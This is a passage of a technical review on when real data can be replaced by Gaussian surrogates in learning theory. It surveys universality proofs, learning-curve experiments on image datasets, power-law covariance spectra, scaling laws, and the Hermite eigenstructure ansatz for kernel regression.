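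Correlations that small can still add up. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) proved the equivalence for one-layer maps, with explicit error bounds, and conjectured that it extends to the outputs of deep image generators. It also showed that ReLU needs stricter conditions than an odd function such as tanh. For ReLU with random directions, the covariance between two remainders is positive and averages about $0.08/k$. If all the weights are equal, these covariances accumulate, and with $d=k$ they nearly double the variance of the noise in the score. The effect is negligible along directions unrelated to the equal-weight one.

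The replacement also implies that a readout cannot learn some labels at this scale, such as $(t\cdot z)^2-1$. Every surrogate feature is a linear function of $z$ plus noise, so it is uncorrelated with this label, and a readout trained with squared loss does no better than a constant guess. Two nonlinearities with the same $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the same learning curves.

### Swapping the samples one at a time

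The Gaussian equivalence property is enough to calculate the test error when the weights are chosen in advance, or when every training step uses a fresh sample, because the current weights are then independent of that sample. Goldt and colleagues used this fact in their work on the hidden manifold model to derive equations that describe the training of a small two-layer network. A single simulated run with 10,000 inputs and 100 latent coordinates followed the equations closely. But ordinary training reuses its samples. The final weights depend on every training input, so the central limit theorem no longer applies to the training scores.

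Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, got around this with a method that Lindeberg introduced in 1922 to prove the central limit theorem. Let $\Phi$ be the smallest achievable total of the losses on all $n$ samples plus the penalty. They aim to show that $\Phi/n$ has the same limit for the real features as for their Gaussian surrogates. They start from the real dataset and replace one sample at a time with a Gaussian one, until all $n$ are Gaussian.

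A single sample contributes an amount of order 1 to $\Phi$, so one swap changes $\Phi/n$ by at most about $1/n$. This bound is too weak, because $n$ such changes could add up to a difference that does not vanish as $n$ grows. The expected change per swap must therefore shrink faster than $1/n$.

To show that it is, remove sample $i$ altogether and fit weights $\theta_{-i}$ to the remaining $n-1$ samples, some of them real and some already Gaussian. These weights are independent of sample $i$ in both its versions. Now put the sample back, as a feature vector $r$ with label $y$. Before refitting, its score is $s=\theta_{-i}\cdot r$. Refitting moves the score to a new value $v$, which lowers the loss on this sample at some cost to the fit on the others. To a good approximation, $\Phi$ rises by

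$$\min_v\Big\{\ell(y,v)+\frac{(v-s)^2}{2\gamma}\Big\},$$

where a large $\gamma$ means that the weights can shift this sample's score cheaply.

The number $\gamma$ is a quadratic function of $r$ and concentrates around the same value for the real and the Gaussian version of the sample. The rise in $\Phi$ therefore depends on the sample only through $s$ and $y$. Because $\theta_{-i}$ is independent of $r$, the central limit theorem does apply to $s$, and the joint distribution of $s$ and $y$ is nearly the same in both versions. The expected rises differ by about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. One swap changes the expected value of $\Phi/n$ by about $1/(n\sqrt d)$, so all $n$ swaps together change it by about $1/\sqrt d$, which vanishes as $d$ grows.

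The formula for the rise also shows how training distorts the scores. With squared loss $\tfrac12(y-v)^2$, the minimum is at $v=(s+\gamma y)/(1+\gamma)$, so including a sample in the training set shrinks the error on it by a factor of $1+\gamma$. The mean squared training error is therefore the test error divided by $(1+\gamma)^2$. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* derives the same relation by a different method. For most other losses, $v$ is a nonlinear function of $s$, so the training scores are not Gaussian even when the data are. A justification of the surrogate therefore cannot assume that all the scores in the training objective are Gaussian.

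Hu and Lu extend the argument from the training objective to the test error by adding a small multiple $\tau$ of the score's variance on new data to the objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to $\tau$ at $\tau=0$ is the trained model's score variance. If the minimum agrees for real and Gaussian features at every small $\tau$, so does this derivative. Adding a second term gives the covariance between the score and $t\cdot z$ in the same way. The variance and covariance determine the test error when the score and $t\cdot z$ are jointly Gaussian.

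The theorem assumes standard Gaussian latents, random Gaussian directions, a strongly convex penalty and an odd $\sigma$, which excludes ReLU. Hu and Lu regard the oddness requirement as a limitation of their proof. In their simulation of ridge regression with ReLU features, the errors were already very close to the Gaussian predictions with 200 latent coordinates and 600 samples.

### Which directions the weights may take

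The central limit step breaks down if the trained weights pick out a few coordinates. For random features, Hu and Lu could prove that this does not happen. *Universality of empirical risk minimization* turns the requirement into a general condition. Let $g$ be the Gaussian surrogate of $x$. Montanari and Saeed call a symmetric convex set $S$ of weight vectors a domain of Gaussianity if

$$\sup_{\theta\in S}\ \big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(\theta\cdot x)-\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(\theta\cdot g)\,\big|\ \to\ 0$$

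for every bounded Lipschitz function $\varphi$. The supremum means that the scores must become Gaussian for all weight vectors in $S$ at once. If training can only choose weights from $S$, and the scores have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the minimum of the training objective has the same limit for $x$ as for $g$.

The set $S$ depends on the data. For inputs with independent coordinates, it can contain all weight vectors of bounded length whose largest entry tends to zero. This condition allows a unit vector that spreads its weight evenly over 3,072 coordinates, with entries of about 0.018, but excludes one with all its weight on a single coordinate.

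The paper gives two examples in which the equivalence fails outside $S$. In one, every coordinate of $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the weight vector must have length 1, and the loss is zero when the score is $\pm1$ and positive otherwise. Putting all the weight on the first coordinate then gives zero training loss on any number of samples. With Gaussian inputs and enough samples, no choice of weights brings the training loss close to zero.

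In the other example, the weights are spread evenly, with every entry equal to $\pm1/\sqrt d$, but each input has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to $\pm\sqrt d$. Every score is then $\pm1$. If the loss is the absolute value of the score, the training loss is exactly 1, whereas Gaussian inputs with the same covariance give at most about 0.80. Small weights therefore don't guarantee a Gaussian score when the data are sparse. In both examples, only weights with non-Gaussian scores minimize the training objective, and Montanari and Saeed show that this is essentially the only way the training error can differ from its value on Gaussian inputs.

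Montanari and Saeed's proof moves all the samples from Gaussian to real at the same time, along the continuous path $\sin(t)\,x+\cos(t)\,g$, instead of swapping them one by one. Hu and Lu bound how far each swap moves the weights, which requires strong convexity. Montanari and Saeed bound only the change in the minimum value, so their theorem also covers non-convex objectives. It also applies to neural tangent features, which are the derivatives of a two-layer network's output with respect to its first-layer weights at a random starting point. A linear model on these features approximates the network when training barely moves those weights.

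Each application still requires showing that the trained weights lie in $S$. Montanari and Saeed show this for models with more features than samples and no penalty, under some conditions on the features. If such a model has a best-fitting weight vector of bounded length, it also has one with no large entries. They also trained a non-convex model on 200 samples of random features and of neural tangent features, without restricting the weights, and found that the minimizers met the criterion.

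### Learning curves on real images

All of these theorems concern synthetic features. Loureiro and colleagues, in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, conjectured that the equivalence holds for a wide class of datasets and feature maps, and put it to the test on real images. In their model, labels depend on one set of features, the learner sees another set, and all the features are jointly Gaussian. They proved exact formulas for the training and test errors. For ridge regression, the test error is

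$$\rho+q-2m,$$

where $\rho$ is the mean squared label, $q$ the mean squared score and $m$ the mean product of score and label. A short system of equations yields $q$ and $m$ from the covariance of the features, the average of label times features, the number of samples and the strength of the penalty. No other property of the images enters, and there is no parameter to adjust.

One test used ridge regression with $\lambda=10^{-2}$ to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. The team tried raw pixels, 1,953 random features, 1,953 features from a scattering transform (a fixed cascade of wavelet filters), and the kernel that random features approach as their number grows. The formula matched the measured errors in all four cases, including the peak in test error near the point where the model can only just fit every training label.

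For Fashion-MNIST, the task was to separate clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it. The features were the 2,352 outputs of a network's last hidden layer, taken at several stages of training, and the penalty was very weak ($\lambda=10^{-5}$). The formula again followed the measured errors, even though training changed the features drastically and left only 380 independent directions after 200 passes through the data.

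Loureiro and colleagues estimated the covariances from all 70,000 images and trained on subsets. This is a fair test of whether covariances are sufficient, but it doesn't show that a small sample is enough to predict the test error. The predicted and measured errors separated when the training subset approached the full dataset. The model treats the labels as an exact linear function of some features, which a learner with enough data could recover, so its predicted error falls toward zero, while the test error on real images levels off above zero.

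Ridge regression is sensitive only to second-order statistics because its trained weights have the closed form

$$\hat\theta=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ has one row per sample. The data enter only through sample averages of products of two features, or of a feature and the label. These averages have random errors, which could in principle depend on the full distribution of the data. Random matrix theory shows that for many distributions the errors have the same effect on the result in high dimension.

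This reasoning doesn't carry over to other losses or other measures of success. When Loureiro and colleagues kept the Fashion-MNIST setup but counted misclassified images instead of averaging squared errors, the prediction was clearly inaccurate. It also failed for logistic regression that separated animals from other objects in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. With 2,048 training images of 1,024 pixels each, the histogram of scores visibly differed from the predicted bell curve, mainly in the tails. The evidence from real labels supports the surrogate for squared error but is evidence against it for classification.

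### Why one Gaussian suffices for random labels

Classification does match the Gaussian surrogate when labels are assigned by coin flip. Gerace and colleagues tested this in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and scattering features of Fashion-MNIST. With almost no penalty ($\lambda=10^{-15}$), the training losses for all three datasets fell on the curve for Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates. With stronger penalties, each dataset's losses fell on the curve for a single Gaussian with that dataset's covariance. This happened for both the squared loss and the hinge loss, which penalizes every score that is not safely on the correct side.

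The result is puzzling at first, because image datasets contain clusters and a single Gaussian does not. Gerace and colleagues explain it by starting from a Gaussian mixture. The cluster centres help a classifier when the labels differ from cluster to cluster, but random labels are unrelated to the clusters. For random labels, they prove that the limiting training loss doesn't depend on the centres, provided the loss function treats the two labels symmetrically. We can therefore move all the centres to the origin without changing this loss. If the clusters also have the same covariance, the mixture becomes a single Gaussian.

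Without a penalty, even the covariance drops out. Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ are $\Sigma^{1/2}z$ for a standard Gaussian $z$, and a change of weights from $\theta$ to $\Sigma^{1/2}\theta$ absorbs the matrix. For squared loss the paper goes further and shows that any Gaussian mixture, with equal covariances or not, has the limiting training loss

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac dn\Big)\quad\text{for } n>d,$$

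and zero for smaller $n$.

That formula can be derived without Gaussian theory. If the features are full-rank, the predictions that a linear model can make on $n$ training points form a $d$-dimensional subspace. Least squares removes the part of the label vector that lies in this subspace, which for coin-flip labels is on average a fraction $d/n$ of the squared length. With two samples per coordinate, the loss is 0.25 whatever the input distribution, so the agreement for unpenalized squared loss is weak evidence about images. The hinge loss is a better test. Thomas Cover's counting argument shows that, for full-rank data, a linear classifier stops being able to fit random labels perfectly at $n=2d$, but it does not determine the loss for larger $n$, where the images also followed the Gaussian curve.

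Real classes presumably don't have equal covariances. Gerace and colleagues constructed a mixture of two Gaussians in 900 dimensions with the same centre and very different covariances, and the training loss on it differed slightly from that on a single Gaussian. They also found that the covariances of the classes were fairly similar after the random or scattering features were applied. Both observations help explain why the theory worked on real data. But these experiments concern only how well a model fits its training set, because no classifier can beat chance on new random labels.

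### What later work kept

Later papers accept the result for squared loss, even where the scores are not Gaussian, but object to extending it to other losses. Yaakoubi and colleagues argue that Montanari and Saeed's condition, though it seems mild, amounts to assuming a central limit theorem for the score of the trained model. The average trained weight vector may align with structure in the data and so point in a direction along which the data are not approximately Gaussian.

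Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*, prove how much of the central limit argument survives. Fix a new input $x$ and imagine training the model on many independent datasets. For most inputs, the score is distributed approximately as

$$x\cdot\mu+\alpha Z,$$

where $\mu$ is the average trained weight vector, $Z$ is a standard Gaussian number and $\alpha$ is nearly the same for all inputs. The first term is the signal, which need not be Gaussian, and the second is noise from the training sample. Yaakoubi and colleagues had to assume Gaussian weights to obtain this split, and Zhang and colleagues prove it without that assumption. The proof requires the inputs and labels together to satisfy a Poincaré inequality with a constant that doesn't grow with the dimension. It covers smooth convex losses of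 bounded slope, such as the logistic loss, with strongly convex penalties. It also covers the lasso, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to zero, if no projection of the data piles up near zero.

Individual trained weights may not be Gaussian even when the data are. Zhang and colleagues give an example, a lasso problem with small extra terms in the objective. The scores can still contain Gaussian noise, because each score adds up many weights.

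The formula explains the success with random labels. If the loss treats the two labels symmetrically and the penalty ignores the sign of the weights, flipping every label reverses the trained weights. Since the flipped labels are just as likely, the average weight vector $\mu$ is zero, which leaves only the Gaussian noise in the score. The mixture that Gerace and colleagues built to break the equivalence violates the Poincaré condition because the noise level $\alpha$ differs between its two clusters.

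With meaningful labels, $\mu$ is not zero. It points towards whatever predicts the label, and the data may be far from Gaussian in that direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that matching covariances does not in general justify replacing the data with Gaussian data, because the error can depend on the joint distribution of features and labels, as Pesce and colleagues had already found for Gaussian mixtures.

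## The case that raw images are close enough to Gaussian

For a linear model on fixed features, only the score has to be nearly Gaussian. Some theorists go further and claim that the pixel covariance of a set of photographs is enough to predict much of how a nonlinear learner performs on them. Part of the evidence is that the eigenvalues of image covariances follow a simple rule, which can explain why test error falls smoothly as the training set grows. The rest is a formula that predicts the test error of kernel regression from the covariance, found by Dhruva Karkada, Joseph Turnbull, Yuxi Liu and James Simon.

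### The eigenvalues of image covariances

The variances along the principal directions of an image dataset, ordered from largest to smallest as $\gamma_1\ge\gamma_2\ge\dots$, fall roughly as a power of their rank over much of the range. A plot of variance against rank with logarithmic scales on both axes is close to a straight line there. Daniel Ruderman described this kind of scaling in natural images in the 1990s. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that newer measurements on machine-learning datasets strengthen Ruderman's claim.

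Those measurements come from Levi and Oz (2025), in *The Underlying Universal Statistical Structure of Natural Datasets*, and from its preprint, *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets* (2023). The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In each of them, roughly the ten largest variances follow no simple rule. A long middle stretch follows

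$$\gamma_i\propto i^{-1-a},$$

and the power law then ends abruptly in a tail of very small variances. The exponent $a$ lies between 0 and 1/2 for all the image sets. Gaussian data with uncorrelated coordinates have equal variances in every direction, which corresponds to $a=-1$, so they are a poor model of images from the start.

Gaussian data with long-range correlations do much better. Levi and Oz start from a $d\times d$ matrix whose entries are $c|i-j|^a$, with 1 added on the diagonal, and use its singular values as the variances of a Gaussian distribution. In the middle stretch these variances are approximately

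$$\gamma_i\approx c\,\Gamma(1+a)\,\Big(\frac di\Big)^{1+a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. For Fashion-MNIST the middle stretch contains about 380 variances, and two numbers, $a$ and $c$, are enough to reproduce it. The exponent also responds to noise as one would hope. When Levi and Oz added more and more Gaussian noise to the Fashion-MNIST images, $a$ fell continuously from about 1/4 to $-1$. For a turbulent fluid, their *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (2023) reports an exponent of about $-2/3$, between images and pure noise.

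This is evidence that image covariances are simple, but not that images are Gaussian. Every covariance matrix is the covariance of some Gaussian distribution, so a Gaussian dataset can match any list of variances. The model also leaves out the principal directions. Its matrix entries grow with the distance between $i$ and $j$ when $a$ is positive, whereas in photographs neighbouring pixels are the most alike. Levi and Oz acknowledge that their analysis ignores spatial information and does not capture the full statistics of images.

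They also examined the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues of the sample covariance, which do not depend on the overall power law. The ratio of the smaller to the larger of two successive gaps averages about 0.386 if the eigenvalues are independent, and about 0.536 for a large symmetric matrix of Gaussian random numbers. The image datasets matched the second value once the sample contained about as many images as coordinates. But uncorrelated Gaussian data match it too, and random matrix theory predicts the same gaps for many non-Gaussian distributions. The result supports using random matrix theory on image datasets but does not determine the shape of their distribution.

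A sharper test is to pass the images through a nonlinear function, because the covariance of the outputs then depends on more than the covariance of the inputs. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) compares the eigenvalues of the output covariances for 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and 60,000 Gaussian vectors of the same covariance, after passing both through the same layers of 3,000 random features. With ReLU, the eigenvalues for real and Gaussian images agreed to within a few percent. With a cubic nonlinearity, $f(y)=y^3$, the eigenvalues for real images were up to 30% larger. Cubing exaggerates extreme values, so the cubic layer is more sensitive to the tails of the distribution.

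In a companion experiment, Paquette and colleagues replaced the Gaussian coordinates with coin flips of the same variance, which are about as far from a bell curve as a symmetric distribution can be. With the cubic function, the largest eigenvalue dropped to 0.30 of its Gaussian value, but with ReLU the eigenvalues still agreed to within a few percent. Because a random ReLU layer gives nearly the same eigenvalues even for data this far from Gaussian, its agreement on CIFAR-10 is better evidence about the layer than about photographs. The agreement is still what matters for predicting what a learner does with such features.

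### From a power law in the covariance to one in the error

In many experiments, a neural network's test error falls as a power of the number of training examples, a relationship called a scaling law. Power-law variances give a simple explanation.

Suppose the label is a weighted sum of the principal coordinates, with weights of equal size. Suppose also that a learner with $n$ samples has learned the $n$ directions of largest variance and nothing about the others. Its squared error is then proportional to the variance in the unlearned directions:

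$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-1-a}\;\approx\;\frac{n^{-a}}{a}.$$

If $a=0.5$, the error falls as $n^{-0.5}$, so four times as much data halves it. Paquette and colleagues fitted an exponent of $1+a=1.29$ to the first 100 variances of CIFAR-10. With $a=0.29$, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data. A fit over ranks 11 to 200 gave an exponent of 1.35, and halving the error then takes about 7 times as much. A small uncertainty in the exponent therefore makes a large difference to any extrapolation.

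With equal variances, the error falls linearly rather than as a power law. A learner that has learned $n$ of $d$ equally important directions has an error proportional to $1-n/d$. If the squared weights in the label fall off as $i^{-b}$, the error falls as $n^{-(a+b)}$, so a label that depends mostly on the leading directions is easier to learn.

This account doesn't explain why the scaling laws of large networks continue over many orders of magnitude, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 directions and the sum therefore ends at $n=3{,}072$. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, address this with a model that applies a linear readout to nonlinear random features of data with power-law variances. They solve it exactly in the limit of many samples and many features. The nonlinearity extends the power law to more directions than the input has. The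 test error then falls as a power of the number of samples or of features until the other number becomes the limiting factor, and it is best to increase both in proportion. The scaling law breaks down when either number exceeds the dimension of the space that generates the data.

Paquette and colleagues later proved part of this picture for Gaussian inputs and polynomial nonlinearities. If the input variances fall as $i^{-1-a}$ and the polynomial has degree $p$, the $i$-th eigenvalue of the feature covariance is of order

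$$\Big(\frac{\log^{p-1}(i+1)}{i}\Big)^{1+a}$$

for almost all $i$. The exponent is unchanged, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of features can grow to nearly the $p$-th power of the input dimension before the result fails, so a quadratic layer could in principle extend a power law from thousands of directions to millions.

The same reasoning may apply to text. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) notes that correlations between pairs of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) also follow an approximate power law. It cites this and the evidence from images as reasons to study kernel regression on Gaussian inputs with power-law covariance.

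### Kernel regression and its eigenfunctions

The most common choice for the similarity function $K(x,x')$ in kernel regression is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width. (The name refers to the shape of the function and implies nothing about the data.) Since kernel regression is linear in its nonlinear features, its behaviour depends on the principal directions of those features. As functions of the input, these directions are the eigenfunctions $\varphi$ of the kernel, which satisfy

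$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\varphi(x')\big]=\lambda\,\varphi(x).$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the features in that direction.

Earlier theory already gave the test error in terms of the eigenvalues. Write the target function as $v_1\varphi_1+v_2\varphi_2+\dots$, and let $\delta$ be the strength of the ridge penalty. First find the number $\kappa$ that solves

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}=n.$$

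Without label noise, the mean squared test error is then approximately

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i\big(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\big)^2}\;\sum_i\Big(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\Big)^2v_i^2 .$$

The number $\kappa$ acts as a threshold that falls as the sample grows. The learner has mostly learned the eigenfunctions with $\lambda_i$ well above $\kappa$ and has learned almost nothing about those well below it. The fraction in front accounts for overfitting. These formulas are exact only in idealized limits, but they are accurate in experiments even for modest samples.

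The eigenfunctions are hard to find. The usual method is to compute the similarities between tens of thousands of images and diagonalize the resulting matrix. This gives numerical results but doesn't show which properties of the data produced them.

### The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz

Karkada and colleagues instead propose an explicit formula, which they call an ansatz, or an educated guess at the form of a solution. It applies to rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. Examples include the Gaussian kernel and the neural tangent kernel of a very wide, fully connected network.

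If all inputs have the same length, a rotation-invariant kernel is a function of the inner product alone, and we can expand it as

$$K(x,x')=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(x\cdot x')^\ell .$$

Karkada and colleagues compute the coefficients $c_\ell$ at the typical length of the data, $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$. For the Gaussian kernel, $c_\ell$ is proportional to $\sigma^{-2\ell}$. Let $z_i$ be the $i$-th principal coordinate of $x$, rescaled to variance 1. The ansatz has one eigenfunction for every choice of whole-number powers $k_1,\dots,k_d$:

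$$\lambda_k=c_{|k|}\;\gamma_1^{k_1}\gamma_2^{k_2}\cdots\gamma_d^{k_d},\qquad \varphi_k(x)=h_{k_1}(z_1)\,h_{k_2}(z_2)\cdots h_{k_d}(z_d),$$

where $|k|=k_1+\dots+k_d$ is the total degree. The functions $h$ are the normalized Hermite polynomials, which have average square 1 and are uncorrelated with one another under a standard Gaussian. The first few are

$$h_0=1,\quad h_1=z,\quad h_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

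This formula depends on the images only through their covariance. The kernel affects the eigenvalues through $c_\ell$ but not the eigenfunctions.

One coordinate is enough to see where the polynomials come from. Let $x$ be Gaussian with variance $\gamma$, and use a Gaussian kernel whose squared width $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $\gamma$. The kernel is then the inner product of two feature vectors, each approximately

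$$\Big(1,\ \frac{x}{\sigma},\ \frac{x^2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma^2},\ \frac{x^3}{\sqrt6\,\sigma^3},\ \dots\Big).$$

Each feature is much smaller than the one before, so we can find the principal directions one at a time. The constant feature is the largest and gives $\varphi_0=1$. The next direction is $x$, which is already uncorrelated with a constant, so $\varphi_1=x/\sqrt\gamma$, with eigenvalue $\gamma/\sigma^2$.

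The third feature, $x^2$, overlaps with the constant because its average is $\gamma$ and not zero. Subtracting the overlap and rescaling gives $\varphi_2=(x^2/\gamma-1)/\sqrt2$, which is $h_2$. Its eigenvalue is

$$\frac{c_2}{2}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x^2\varphi_2]\big)^2=\frac{c_2}{2}\,\big(\sqrt2\,\gamma\big)^2=c_2\gamma^2 .$$

Continuing in this way (the Gram–Schmidt process) produces all the Hermite polynomials, with eigenvalues $c_\ell\gamma^\ell$.

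The derivation also shows how the eigenfunctions depend on the shape of the data distribution. A uniform distribution would give Legendre polynomials instead. If a coordinate takes only the values $\sqrt\gamma$ and $-\sqrt\gamma$, then $x^2$ is constant, and subtracting its average leaves zero. The formula would still assign this missing eigenfunction an eigenvalue of $c_2\gamma^2$.

Karkada and colleagues prove two theorems for Gaussian data in any number of dimensions. The first shows that the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel approach those of the ansatz as the kernel's width grows. The second shows that, for any kernel that depends only on the inner product and whose coefficients satisfy $c_{\ell+1}\le\varepsilon c_\ell$, the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. In both limits the kernel itself approaches a constant, but the theorems also fix the relative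 sizes of all the smaller eigenvalues, which determine what the learner learns first. In concurrent work, *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) characterizes the eigenvalues for polynomial kernels on Gaussian data and shows that they inherit the power law of the covariance. According to Karkada and colleagues, its bounds agree with the ansatz.

### A worked example

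For Gaussian data with two coordinates of variance 1 and 0.25, and a Gaussian kernel with squared width 10, each additional degree in a coordinate multiplies the eigenvalue by one tenth of that coordinate's variance. The table gives the eigenvalues relative to that of the constant function. An identity that Gustav Mehler published in 1866 also gives the exact values for this kernel.

| Eigenfunction | Ansatz | Exact |
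|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.1 | 0.084 |
| $z_2$ | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| $(z_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.01 | 0.0070 |
| $z_1z_2$ | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| $(z_1^3-3z_1)/\sqrt6$ | 0.001 | 0.00059 |
| $(z_2^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.000625 | 0.00057 |

The model learns these functions from top to bottom as the sample grows. When the threshold $\kappa$ has fallen to 0.01 on the same scale, the error remaining before the correction for overfitting is under 1% of the original for the target $z_1$, 8% for $z_2$, 25% for the first quadratic, 64% for the product and 89% for the last row. A cubic function of the wide coordinate comes before a quadratic function of the narrow one, so the order does not depend on degree alone.

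At this width, the ansatz overestimates the first eigenvalue by about 20% and the cubic eigenvalue by about 70%, but it predicts the order of the eigenvalues correctly. The errors shrink as the kernel widens, though more slowly for high-degree functions.

### Predictions for real images

The theorems assume Gaussian data, so experiments are needed to test whether the ansatz works for photographs. Karkada and colleagues used three large datasets: CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet-32 (ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels). SVHN and ImageNet-32 contain real photographs, but the CIFAR-5m images come from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, so they could be somewhat smoother than real photographs.

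To predict a learning curve, they also need the coefficients $v_i$ of the target function, which they estimated from 80,000 labelled images and 30,000 Hermite polynomials. Ordinary linear regression gave poor estimates, so they fitted the polynomials one at a time, each to what the earlier ones had left unexplained. This worked on Gaussian data, but on real images it overestimated some coefficients, because the polynomials are correlated when the data are not quite Gaussian. They corrected this by applying the Gram–Schmidt process to the polynomials' values on the images.

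With these coefficients, the predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones. For CIFAR-5m, the targets included polynomials of the principal coordinates and real distinctions, such as vehicles versus animals. For SVHN, they included even versus odd digits and prime versus composite digits. For ImageNet-32, Karkada and colleagues predicted how many images the learner needs to reduce the error on various polynomials to 0.5, and got both the numbers and the trend right. A Gaussian model with equal variances in all directions gave clearly different curves, so the unequal variances are essential to the explanation.

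The formula also avoids a problem with the numerical method, which diagonalizes a matrix of similarities between 25,000 images. The smallest eigenvalues of a finite matrix are distorted, so the numerical predictions became worse as the training set approached 25,000 images.

The covariance supplies the eigenvalues and the basic form of the eigenfunctions, but it is not enough to predict the curves. The Gram–Schmidt step uses the correlations between polynomials on real images, which depend on higher moments of the pixels. Estimating the coefficients also requires about as many labelled images as the largest training set whose error one wants to predict. The same decomposition of the labels then works for every kernel.

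### When the ansatz works

Karkada and colleagues identify three conditions for success and show that violating any one of them usually causes the ansatz to fail.

The coefficients $c_\ell$ must fall quickly enough that $c_{\ell+1}\gamma_1$ is much smaller than $c_\ell$. For a Gaussian kernel, this means $\sigma^2$ must be much larger than the largest variance. On synthetic data with a largest variance of 0.83, the predictions broke down when the width fell to about 1. The derivation takes the features one at a time and requires a clear order of size, which they no longer had at that width.

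Some kernels also need data of high effective dimension, because the expansion in $x\cdot x'$ assumes that all inputs have about the same length. The Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|/\sigma}$, has a sharp point at $x=x'$, and its expansion diverges for inputs longer than the typical length, which includes about half of all Gaussian samples. Karkada and colleagues still get good results by stopping the series between degree 5 and degree 10, provided the effective dimension is at least about 20. Raw photographs have a lower effective dimension than that, so the team shrank the largest variances relative to the others and rescaled every image to the same length before using the Laplace kernel or the neural tangent kernel. Without the rescaling, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on real labels failed. The successes on images with unaltered variances came from the Gaussian kernel, which is smooth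 and does not need high effective dimension.

The remaining condition is that the data be "Gaussian enough". Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted and actual eigenvalues and eigenfunctions for four datasets, using 8,000 samples of each and a Gaussian kernel of width 3. The fit was best for CIFAR-10, followed by SVHN and then MNIST. It was poor for the table of mushroom attributes, where the predictions matched only the rough trend. The datasets' histograms become less bell-shaped in the same order.

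On this evidence, the theory works better on more complex data, the opposite of what one might expect. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the "blessings of dimensionality". A plausible mechanism is that each principal coordinate of a photograph sums contributions from many objects, textures and lighting conditions, as in a central limit theorem, while a handwritten digit consists of a few strokes on a blank background. But four datasets are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides complexity. Karkada and colleagues also leave open the problem of finding a precise measure of how Gaussian a dataset is.

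### Does a predictable loss mean anything?

One could object that the power laws are real but don't matter. In the model of Maloney and colleagues, the features are random and never change, yet the test error follows a scaling law. If we trained a model on Gaussian noise with the covariance of a text corpus, the loss would fall as the scaling law predicts, even though the noise contains no sentences to understand. On this view, a smooth loss curve is not evidence that a network has found useful representations, and whatever makes large networks capable must come from structure that the covariance leaves out.

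This seems right as a point about scaling laws, and Maloney and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They suggest that some architectures may extend the power law of the data better than others, and that this may be why transformers scale so well, but they did not investigate the idea.

The objection is weaker against the kernel experiments, which predict the error on labels that people care about. For example, the pixel covariance largely explains how many examples a kernel needs to tell vehicles from animals. But a kernel's features are fixed in advance, so these results don't explain why trained networks usually do better on images than kernels, even though Karkada and colleagues also found their predicted order of learning in small trained networks.

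Another objection is that simple models may succeed for reasons unrelated to Gaussian data. Linear regression on random data reproduces several behaviours of real networks, including scaling laws and double descent, in which the test error rises and then falls again as the model grows. Vaintrob, in *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, offers an explanation based on how networks learn. It has four assumptions:

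- The internal workings of a network split into many features, each in its own low-dimensional space.
- Within each of these spaces, the data lie on a fairly smooth surface.
- The function to be learned is approximately linear over short distances on that surface.
- Many weight updates noticeably affect only a small cluster of similar examples.

A smooth target is roughly linear over a small enough region. If an update affects only points within such a region, it is in effect solving a small linear regression. Learning would then look like linear regression even if the data as a whole were far from Gaussian. The argument needs the low-dimensional spaces, because random points in a high-dimensional space have no close neighbours.

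Vaintrob calls this a "hot take" and expresses much more confidence in the four assumptions than in the conclusion. The post reports no experiments. Local linearity also can't replace the Gaussian explanation for kernel regression. Kernel regression is exactly linear in its features by construction, so the only question is what those features look like on real images. The quality of the predictions varied with the dataset as the Gaussian account would suggest.

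Both explanations could be partly right for trained networks, but they lead to different predictions. If Gaussian data are the reason, a single regression with the right covariance should describe the network, and the fit should be better for photographs than for digits. Vaintrob instead expects a collection of different regressions to work better than any single one, with the mix of linear and nonlinear behaviour depending on how finely one divides the data.

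## The case for smooth transformations of Gaussian noise

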